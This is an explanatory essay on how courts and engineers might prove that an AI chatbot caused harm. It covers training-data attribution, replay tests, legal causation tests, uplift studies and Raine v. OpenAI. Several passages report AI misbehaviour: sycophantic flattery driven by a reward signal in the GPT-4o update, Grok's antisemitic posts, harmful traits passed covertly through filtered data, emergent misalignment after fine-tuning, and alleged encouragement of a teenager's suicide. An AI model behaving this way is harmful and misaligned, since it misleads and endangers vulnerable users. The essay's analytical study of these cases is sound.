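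The influence formula assumes a small change, so its estimate can be inaccurate when an engineer removes many examples together, as Basu, You and Feizi (2019) showed in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. In the one-parameter model above, the formula would predict only 80% of the true change if an engineer removed a fifth of the data. For a group that someone can name in advance, retraining is the better test because it takes only a few runs rather than billions.

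### Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because engineers start each run from random parameters and shuffle the examples. If the retrained model declines to write the hostel post, the cause might be the missing data or chance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should therefore describe how the data shifts the range of models that training might produce. In one of their experiments, removing an example hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

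However, the worker was injured after one specific model wrote one post. Ilyas and Engstrom address this by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only a change in the data can alter the result. This suits a claim about one model, but the developer must have recorded those details and be able to reproduce the run.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Then they filtered the lists and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, only on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" about 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another version, the teacher gave harmful advice. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student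 still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open questions.

A lawyer could read every line of that training data and find only numbers, so the developer's record of which model generated them would be better evidence. It is uncertain how common the problem is outside the laboratory. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. That work examined openly downloadable models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

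In emergent misalignment, the training data is visibly bad, but the harm appears on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a larger effect in Llama-3.3-70B, whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

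If a deployer had fine-tuned the hostel chatbot on reckless investment tips, a search for training examples about migrants would miss the cause. The developer might still share responsibility, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a model's state before fine-tuning helps predict which answers will go wrong.

Data attribution can help here because it measures an example's effect rather than its topic. Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had another model grade answers for misalignment, traced the bad answers to the fine-tuning data and removed the most influential examples. This reduced misalignment at least as much as a leading filter for harmful content. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) proposes a simpler score for tracing a loss of safety, based on how closely a training document's gradient aligns with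 those of chosen target texts.

### Who can run these tests

All of these methods need the training data, and the gradient methods also need the model's parameters. MAGIC and SOURCE also need checkpoints, copies of the model that engineers save during training. Even developers who release their models often withhold the data and checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can therefore use MAGIC and SOURCE on models such as Llama and Qwen only for fine-tuning they have done themselves.

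The worker would have to obtain the rest through the court. Such access has some precedent. In the copyright case over ChatGPT's logs, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on computers it controlled. The experts were looking for copies of articles, though, which takes far less computing power than attribution and requires no retraining.

### Replaying the conversation

An engineer can test an instruction or a safeguard without retraining the model. They restore the model version, the hidden instructions (the "system prompt"), the settings and the user's messages, then run the request many times because the model picks words partly at random. They then change one thing and repeat the runs.

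Suppose the hostel chatbot states the claim as established fact in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 20 of 100 when it is also instructed to mark unverified claims. That difference of 70 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, would be good evidence that the missing instruction mattered. It would also help a plaintiff who alleges a design defect, because many American states expect the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The engineer should also run both versions on ordinary requests, since the developer would want to know what else the instruction changed.

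Replay is less reliable for long conversations. If the altered chatbot gives a different third answer, the user would probably have written a different fourth message, which isn't in the log. The developer may also have retired the model. And if the alleged defect lies in how the developer rewarded answers during training, no instruction can undo it. The engineer must compare saved versions of the model from before and after the change, or repeat part of the training.

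### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had such a pair of versions in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 25 April, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

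OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the line on his blog and called the post "relatively thin", though he was impressed that OpenAI had published it at all. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that the company had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said that a new reward signal based on those ratings had probably weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other tests and a trial with users looked good.

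This account is unusually useful to a plaintiff because the developer itself connected a behaviour to a training decision and to a warning it had discounted. But it describes only a general tendency, so someone who acted on the chatbot's encouragement that weekend would still have to show that the earlier version would have answered differently, preferably by replaying the conversation on both versions. The rollback itself may be inadmissible as proof of fault, because American federal courts exclude evidence of later repairs for that purpose to avoid discouraging them. Many courts do admit a company's investigation of what went wrong.

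### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages on X in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update on 7 July had accidentally restored "deprecated instructions" affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said it had found the lines responsible through a replay test, in which it removed parts of the instructions and reran the system. Those lines included instructions not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

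The company also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). According to Maginative, however, Musk wrote on 12 July that hours of work on Grok's instructions had not fixed the problem, and he blamed "too much garbage" in the foundation model.

Both explanations could be right. The instructions might have set off behaviour that the model had already learned from its data, in which case each was a but-for cause. Engineers could test this by running the old instructions on several other models and running Grok's model without them. If only the combination produced antisemitic posts, xAI's tests would have identified a real cause without ruling out the model as another. Outsiders could not do this properly, because xAI published its system prompts but, as The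 Decoder pointed out, disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

### What an expert would have to show

It isn't clear whether any court has relied on a data-attribution score. Quirke and colleagues present data-attribution methods as tools for debugging models and selecting data, and Sindlinger and colleagues add crediting and paying the data's owners as a use. An expert who used a score to prove causation would be asking the judge to accept a new use of these methods.

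In American federal courts, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method that was reliably applied. For the hostel post, the expert would need the actual training data and model, or a convincing reason why a substitute would behave the same way. The expert would also need to report how well the method predicted the results of actually retraining a comparable model. A score of 0.97 from fine-tuning a small model would not support a claim about the original training of a much larger one.

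The other side would ask why the expert chose that method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had given negative results. An expert could reduce that suspicion by naming the method, the output and the measure before seeing any scores, and by reporting results from at least one different kind of method. The most convincing evidence would come from removing the suspect examples and retraining the model several times with different random starts. The expert would do the same with equally large random removals, then count how often each model writes the post.

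Even then, the expert would have shown only what effect the data had. The worker would still need evidence that someone at the company chose that data, or failed to check it, when a careful developer would have acted differently.

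## Testing whether the output made a difference

Suppose the worker has proved that the chatbot wrote the hostel post and that a choice by the developer led it to present the rumour as news. The worker must now prove that the injury depended on the post. American courts usually start with the but-for test, but have developed alternatives for cases where nearly everyone finds its answer wrong.

### Choosing the comparison

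The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the common law that many courts follow, uses the but-for test as its general rule. The worker must therefore show that the developer's conduct was necessary for the injury. That conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. The post, the user's request, the platform's recommendation and the attacker's decision can all be but-for causes of the same injury.

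To apply the test, a court has to imagine events that never happened. This example assumes that a crowd outside the hostel turns violent if it grows beyond 100 people and otherwise goes home. Two hundred people came. Perhaps 20 would have come if the post had never existed, 80 if the user had written a clumsier version without help, and 110 if the chatbot had written the post but called the claim unconfirmed. The worker would have escaped injury in the first two cases but not in the third.

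The right comparison depends on what the developer did wrong. In negligence, the plaintiff normally has to connect the injury to the careless part of the defendant's conduct. If the worker argues that the chatbot should have marked the claim as unconfirmed, the suit fails because 110 people would still have come. If the worker argues that the chatbot should have refused the request, the suit survives because the user would have written the clumsier version and only 80 people would have come. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that courts only "occasionally and inconsistently" deny liability on the ground that the harm did not depend on the culpable aspect of the act.

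Passing the but-for test is not always enough for liability. Suppose the user's own draft had called for an attack and the chatbot toned it down. The injury that happened might still depend on the chatbot's wording, since the original draft would have drawn different people at a different hour. But courts generally don't hold a defendant liable for an act that made the harm less likely.

### When either post would have been enough

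In a variant of this case, a local resident writes a separate version of the rumour without using AI and publishes it at the same moment. Either post alone would have drawn 150 people, but because many people see both, only 200 come. If either post had been missing, the other would still have drawn a violent crowd. Neither post therefore counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though the worker would not have been hurt if neither had been published.

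Courts first dealt with this problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire of uncertain origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's highest court allowed the railway to be held liable even if the other fire would have done the same damage. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third), as reproduced by Open Casebook, takes the same approach: if each of several acts alone would have been a factual cause of the harm "at the same time", each counts as a factual cause. Sebok (2024) reads the section as firmly adopting *Anderson*'s approach, whether the other cause was wrongful or innocent.

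That would be enough for the worker in the two-post case, but it does not cover every crowd. In the original example, without the resident, suppose each of the three accounts brought 60 people and the other 20 heard about the gathering elsewhere. If any one account had not posted, 140 people would have come, and if only one had posted, 80 would have. No single account was necessary or sufficient for the violence.

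Here, a claim against the chatbot's developer passes the but-for test more easily than a claim against any of the accounts. All three accounts copied the chatbot's text, so without it, and with nothing to replace it, only 20 people would have come. A cause earlier in the chain can pass the test even when each later cause fails it.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed a broader test in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and the law professor Richard Wright refined it in 1985. Wright called a cause a "necessary element of a sufficient set", or NESS. An investigator looks for a group of conditions that were actually present and together were enough to produce the harm, then checks whether the group would still have been enough without the suspected cause. Fumerton and Kress wrote in *Causation and the Law* (2001) that Wright's analysis was the most successful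 and influential recent work on the subject, and that most scholars thought it improved on Hart and Honoré's. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces part of the idea to the philosopher J.L. Mackie.

The first of the three accounts, the second account and the 20 other people together make a crowd of 140, which is enough. Without the first account, only 80 remain, which is too few. The first account is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other two. The law firm Morrison Mahoney notes that the Restatement (Third) adopts this idea under the name "sufficient causal sets".

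A drawback of this test is that tiny contributions also count. A fourth account that persuaded just one person to come would qualify, because a group of that person and exactly 100 others passes the threshold only with that person included. The Restatement (Third) deals with this separately, by excluding trivial contributions to a causal set from the scope of liability. Courts have been less consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they always impose liability for a large cause that was sufficient by itself, but only sometimes for the small causes beside it.

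A more basic difficulty with using NESS on crowds is that nobody knows how many people it takes for a crowd to injure someone. Fire investigators know roughly how much heat will ignite a house, but the threshold of 100 people is invented. Critics of NESS have long objected that an investigator must already understand what causes what before deciding which sets were sufficient. That objection seems strong for human behaviour, so the worker would need evidence about this particular crowd, such as video showing that people held back until it grew.

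### The substantial-factor test

The first two Restatements used a looser test, which required the defendant's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. The test was meant partly for cases like the merging fires, but courts began to use it much more widely. The Restatement (Third) dropped it. In an opinion excerpted by Tort Report (2009), a federal appeals court said this was because the phrase had caused misunderstanding. Morrison Mahoney reports the objections that "substantial" turned a factual question into one of degree and could make the plaintiff's burden lighter or heavier than it should be.

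The highest court in Massachusetts accepted those objections in 2021. It concluded that the but-for test is appropriate in most cases, "including those involving multiple alleged causes" (quoted in Garmisa, 2021). If the hostel were in Boston, the worker therefore could not rely on the looser wording just because several people had spread the rumour.

California still uses the substantial-factor test, which matters because so many of the suits against OpenAI are there. Its standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. Judges normally add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which reintroduces the but-for test. They omit that sentence when independent causes would each have been enough to cause the harm. The Los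 Angeles jury that found against Meta and YouTube in the K.G.M. case in 2026 answered a substantial-factor question.

For the hostel post, a California jury could treat all three accounts as substantial factors without hearing about sufficient sets. It could also reasonably decide that an account which brought only one person was not a substantial factor. The substantial-factor test is easier to use than NESS, but it gives jurors little help with hard cases because they must decide what "substantial" means.

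### Holding other events fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more formal definition of an "actual cause" in the early 2000s. Halpern simplified it in 2015. That version works as follows:

1. Write down the events that matter and how each one depends on the others.
2. Check that the suspected cause and the harm both happened.
3. Imagine that the suspected cause had not happened. While doing so, you may hold any of the other events fixed as they actually turned out. If the harm disappears under at least one such choice, the suspected cause passes.
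4. Check that the suspected cause contains nothing superfluous. If part of it would pass alone, only that part is the cause.

The but-for test is the special case in which nothing is held fixed. The two disagree when one cause gets in ahead of another. Suppose the local resident had scheduled a post for seven o'clock that would have drawn 150 people. The chatbot's post appeared at six, the resident saw it and cancelled. Let C be 1 if the chatbot's post appears, R be 1 if the resident's appears, and V be 1 if there is a violent crowd. Then:

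R = 1 − C

V = 1 if C = 1 or R = 1

The chatbot posted (C = 1), the resident did not (R = 0), and the crowd turned violent (V = 1). Under the but-for test, setting C to 0 makes R equal 1, so the crowd still turns violent and the chatbot's post is not a cause. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, an analyst may hold R at its actual value of 0. Setting C to 0 then makes V equal 0, so the chatbot's post is a cause. This matches ordinary judgement, since everyone in the crowd came because of the chatbot's post.

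The variations above come out like this:

| Suspected cause | But-for | NESS | Halpern–Pearl (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's post, with nothing to replace it | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Chatbot's post, published alongside the resident's | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |
| One of the three accounts | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Chatbot's post, after which the resident cancelled | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |

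Halpern–Pearl is not a legal test, but it usually gives much the same result as NESS. Its advantage is that an expert has to write down the assumptions, so the other side can challenge them. The result can change depending on which events the expert includes. Leaving the resident out of the model would make the case look simpler than it was, and adding the resident's private doubts about posting might change the conclusion about whether the second crowd would have formed.

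### The defence that the information was available elsewhere

AI developers make a but-for argument when they say that a chatbot's answer made no difference if the user could have found the same facts with a search engine. OpenAI argued this when it was criticized over the shooting at Florida State University, saying that the answers ChatGPT gave to the shooter's questions were available elsewhere.

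Under the but-for test, the court has to decide whether this person would have looked for the information, found it and acted on it without the chatbot. Public availability shows only that they could have found it. A browser history full of searches for the same facts would be strong evidence for the developer. The developer's argument is weaker if the person asked only the chatbot and their questions suggested they knew very little.

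A chatbot can also make a difference by saving the user time. A few hours may not matter to someone who has planned for months, but they can matter when an impulse might fade or an opportunity is brief. If an unrelated march was due to pass the hostel at seven, and the user would have needed until nine to write the post without the chatbot, the post would have come too late. The law also treats bringing a death forward as causing it, so a developer can't avoid liability simply by arguing that the user would eventually have caused the death without the chatbot.

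Tailoring makes a bigger difference in the hostel case. Anyone in the town could have heard the rumour, but no one had yet written it up as a convincing news report. Unlike a public web page, a chatbot can fit general facts to a user's circumstances, answer follow-up questions and correct mistakes. The developer would have to argue that the user could have written something equally persuasive without help.

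The defence that the information was available elsewhere does not cover encouragement. If a chatbot urges a hesitant user to go ahead, it hardly matters that the facts were in a library. Researchers can study the effect of encouragement separately from the effect of information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people change their beliefs or behaviour when something real is at stake. Proving that encouragement worked requires evidence about the person, in addition to any log showing that the chatbot gave it.

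A plaintiff can also make a legal reply that a search nobody ran is like the resident's cancelled post, because the chatbot's answer came first and displaced it. Courts generally impose liability for the cause that acted first and ignore the one it displaced, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This helps a plaintiff who says the chatbot supplied instructions. It helps much less if the complaint is that the developer failed to install a safeguard, because courts are more reluctant to impose liability for an omission when the harm would have happened anyway. The same conversation can support either description, so the parties would likely dispute which one fits.

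### What controlled studies have found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people perform with an AI system than with other resources alone. In most studies the comparison group can search the internet, so the results are directly relevant to the "available elsewhere" defence. The best evidence comes from biology and cybersecurity, where governments and developers worry most about misuse.

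*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on one task and got further through the individual steps.

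This result leaves open whether AI made a difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since the models date from mid-2025 and people are getting better at using them.

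The benefit was much clearer for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, which suggests the novices were not getting everything they could from the tools.

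The two studies are compatible because answering a hard question is different from carrying out a long procedure by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An expert who used the 4.16 figure in court to show that a chatbot had made a physical act possible would be claiming far more than the figure supports.

A cybersecurity trial found a similar pattern. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools. The effect on completing a whole simulated attack was mostly too small or uncertain to be statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion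 rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the early questions. The researchers think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, which makes it difficult to separate information from encouragement even in a controlled trial.

Most earlier trials found little benefit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a review of evidence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students that found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, not significant after correction for multiple tests. An Anthropic trial with 30 experts that year found no significant benefit. Results for newer models were higher, including an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, but that comparison was reported without a significance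 test.

These studies weaken both the blanket claim that a chatbot adds nothing to a search engine and the opposite assumption that access to a capable model is enough to turn a novice into a threat. But a court would need to be careful about applying them to one person, because the participants were volunteers doing set tasks, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. The studies also concern difficult technical work. When the facts at issue are simple and easy to find, as they may be in a shooting or a suicide, the information probably adds less and the dispute shifts to what else the chatbot did.

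### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes a wrongful death claim, along with claims for defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence.

The family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death in two ways. Their lawsuit says it provided information about suicide methods, including the one he used (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The lawsuit also alleges that it "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place". *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the family, says the chatbot validated and encouraged his plans and gave him detailed instructions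 in his final hours.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Its court filing, quoted by ThePrint, cites Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

A San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with 12 other cases in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order titled them *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). Swift (2026) reported from a July hearing that the litigation could last for years, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in the same court. *Raine* does not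 appear to have reached trial or a ruling on causation by early December 2026.

Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. Adam could have had suicidal thoughts for years and still have been alive that summer if ChatGPT had responded differently. Under the Restatement (Third), later conduct can still be a but-for cause when there was also an earlier or innocent cause. On factual cause, his history helps OpenAI only if a jury concludes from it that he would have died at about the same time anyway. Evidence that he was at high risk makes that argument more plausible but is not enough on its own.

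If more than 100 suggestions to seek help made no difference, it is hard for the family to argue that a few more, or a clearer warning, would have saved him. But the family can instead argue that the chatbot should have ended the conversation, which would have withheld both the method information and the alleged encouragement, regardless of the earlier referrals. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it to block conversations about self-harm.

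Engineers could replay Adam's messages on a version of ChatGPT with that safeguard to find out where it would have stopped, but they could not test what Adam would have done next. He might have confided in someone, opened another chatbot or searched for the same information. The jury would have to judge what he would have done from his messages, his earlier behaviour and the testimony of people who knew him. Timing could matter a great deal, because a plan that changed soon after particular replies would support the family's case, while a plan settled before the conversations turned to suicide would support OpenAI's.

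### Taking the victim as found

OpenAI could not win simply by showing that a less vulnerable teenager would have survived the same conversations. Under a long-standing common-law rule, defendants take their victims as they find them. The usual example is a person with an unusually thin skull who dies from a blow that would only have bruised someone else. Whoever wrongly struck the blow is liable for the death.

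English judges have also applied the rule to a victim's beliefs. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a woman, who then refused a blood transfusion because she was a Jehovah's Witness and died. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter. Applying the same reasoning to a teenager's depression would not be a large extension, although American courts are especially cautious about suicide because it also involves the victim's own act.

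Under the rule, the Raines must still prove that ChatGPT's conduct was wrongful and contributed to the death. Once a plaintiff has proved those things, the rule stops the defendant from using the victim's fragility as an excuse. The rule does not require a court to treat a fragile person as if they had been healthy. In a wrongful-death case, a jury may reduce damages if illness would probably have shortened the person's life anyway.

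OpenAI's evidence about Adam's history could also hurt the company, because it comes from what he told ChatGPT. The thin-skull rule applies even when a defendant had no way of knowing about the victim's vulnerability, but here the conversation contained the warning. The more detailed that history was, the easier it is for the family to argue that a carefully designed system would have responded to it.

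## Harm that shows only in populations

The but-for test and its alternatives help little with the hostel chatbot's many slightly slanted posts about migrants, because nobody can trace any one assault to a particular post. A researcher could still show that the posts caused some of the assaults by comparing towns where many people saw the posts with similar towns where few did.

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, distinguishes general causation (whether something can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused the disease in a particular person). Comparing groups can establish general causation, but someone suing over an injury must also show specific causation.

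### Relative risk and excess cases

Say that equal numbers of migrants live in the two sets of towns. In one year there are 1,000 assaults in the exposed towns and 769 in the others. The relative risk (RR) is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed:

RR = 1,000 / 769 ≈ 1.3

If the towns are alike in every other way, about 769 of the 1,000 assaults would have happened anyway and the other 231 are excess cases. The excess fraction is their share of all the exposed cases:

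excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 0.23

On this evidence, a person assaulted in an exposed town has about a 23% chance of being one of the 231 whose assaults the developer's product caused. A civil court requires more than 50%, so the claim fails. The other 999 claims fail for the same reason, so the developer pays nothing.

The estimate also has a margin of error. With 1,000 assaults against 769, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 1.18 to 1.43, if assaults happen independently. With 100 against 77, the ratio is the same but the interval runs from 0.97 to 1.75, so the researcher couldn't rule out that the posts had no effect. Real assaults tend to cluster, for example after a march or a local crime, which would widen both intervals.

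### Why some courts look for a doubling

The excess fraction is above one half when the relative risk is above 2. Some American courts have therefore treated a relative risk above 2 as the statistical equivalent of "more likely than not".

| Relative risk | Excess cases per 1,000 | Claims that succeed on this figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 231 | None |
| 1.9 | 474 | None |
| 2.1 | 524 | All 1,000 |
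| 5.0 | 800 | All 1,000 |

The best-known example concerns Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that doctors prescribed to about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States. Two children with limb defects sued the manufacturer. Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995) records that a federal appeals court held that, under California law, they had to show that the drug "more than doubled" the likelihood of such defects. The background rate was about one per 1,000 births, so the rate among exposed children had to exceed two per 1,000. None of the children's statistical experts would say that it did, and the court excluded their evidence.

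The court admitted in a footnote that its rule would produce unjust results, because some people injured by a drug would recover nothing. But if everyone exposed could recover, a company would pay many people whose injuries had another cause. The judges thought some unfairness was inevitable when the only proof was a probability.

According to another footnote, a relative risk below 2 can still be enough when combined with evidence that places the claimant in a narrower group at higher risk. In the slanted-posts example, the average relative risk of 1.3 covers every assault in the exposed towns, including those by people who never saw a post. If a claimant's attacker had shared a dozen of the posts and had no history of violence, the relevant comparison would be with similar people who hadn't seen them. The relative risk from that comparison might be far higher, but someone would have to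 measure it.

Other courts have adopted the rule less readily. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a defence lawyer's survey, lists a 1982 decision on swine flu vaccine that accepted the doubling argument and a 1999 appeal decision on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis.

### What the excess fraction misses

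The doubling rule assumes that the excess fraction equals the probability of causation, the chance that the exposure caused a given person's harm. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, showed that the two often differ.

In one hypothetical example, a group of veterans is exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with the 18 expected without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. At least two biological explanations fit these numbers. The radiation may have caused mutations that gave six people leukaemia and left the other 18 cases unaffected. Or it may have brought everyone's leukaemia forward by five years, so that six cases due after the 20-year mark fell before it. If so, the radiation harmed all 24, and the probability of causation is 100%.

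A bigger study would not help, because both explanations predict the same count. Greenland and Robins conclude that using the excess fraction as the probability of causation is biased against the plaintiff.

Timing matters for violence too. Suppose a post provokes a man to attack a migrant in June, when he would otherwise have attacked a different one in November. The year's total is unchanged, so the excess is zero, yet the June victim would have escaped injury without the post. Similarly, a rumour may send a crowd to one hostel instead of another, changing who is injured but not the number of injuries.

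Pearl restated the civil standard as a "probability of necessity", the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's act, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that the excess fraction equals this probability under two conditions.

The first is no confounding, meaning that nothing else explains the difference between the groups. Suppose people in the exposed towns asked the chatbot for such posts because they were already more hostile to migrants. If 900 of the 1,000 assaults would have happened anyway, instead of 769, the posts caused only a net 100 assaults and the probability falls to 10%.

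The second condition is that the exposure never prevents the harm. The diverted crowd violates this condition, because the rumour protected the people in the other hostel. If the posts caused 400 assaults and prevented 169, the net increase is still 231, but the probability of necessity is 40%. Tian and Pearl show that when exposure might protect some people, the excess fraction is only a lower bound on this probability, and the upper bound is usually 1. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 therefore establishes a more than 50% chance that the exposure was necessary for a given harm, but the chance can also exceed 50% when the relative risk is below 2.

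Even when both conditions hold, the calculation covers only whether the harm would have happened within the period studied, so it still leaves out the veterans who would have developed leukaemia in that period anyway but developed it sooner.

When two exposures work together, the probabilities that a harm depended on each can add up to more than 100%. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer rates of 0.12% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone and 4.51% for both. For a smoker with lung cancer who worked with asbestos, the chance that the cancer depended on smoking is 1 − 0.67/4.51, or 85%, and the chance that it depended on asbestos is 79%. These add up to 164% because many of the cancers would not have occurred without both exposures.

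Luo and colleagues bring the total back to 100% by splitting responsibility equally whenever both exposures contributed. This assigns 51.8% to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos and 2.7% to the person's background risk. The same method could be applied to a chatbot's text and a platform's recommendations if anyone had the four rates. But the equal split is an assumption about fairness, and Greenland and Robins had already argued that dividing such cases is a legal question rather than a scientific one.

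### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

The most detailed estimate of how much violence a broadcaster caused concerns Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a Rwandan station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority in 1994. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) made the estimate by comparing villages where hills blocked the signal with nearby villages that could receive it.

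The study covered 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages. Yanagizawa-Drott used transmitter data and a digital terrain map to predict what share of each village could receive the station. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and more than 430,000 for individual violence. He compared villages within the same small district and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether hills blocked the signal.

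Villages with full coverage had 62–69% more prosecutions than villages with none, a relative risk of 1.62 to 1.69. This means that 38–41% of the participation in a fully covered village was excess. The estimate would fall short of a doubling rule, even though the station urged its listeners to kill their neighbours.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to the broadcasts. The estimate includes 6,000 militia members recruited in villages with reception and 16,000 more recruited through the influence of neighbouring villages, most likely because local leaders who heard the station mobilised people face to face. Such spillover complicates the study of diffuse harm, because a village without reception is a poor comparison if listeners from the next village recruit there. A researcher who ignored this spillover would have missed most of the effect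 on militias.

Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, since more surviving witnesses in a village might have led to more prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore checked the results against a household survey of deaths and found a relationship in the same direction. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a much less extreme station, had no significant effect, so simply having a radio signal is unlikely to explain the result.

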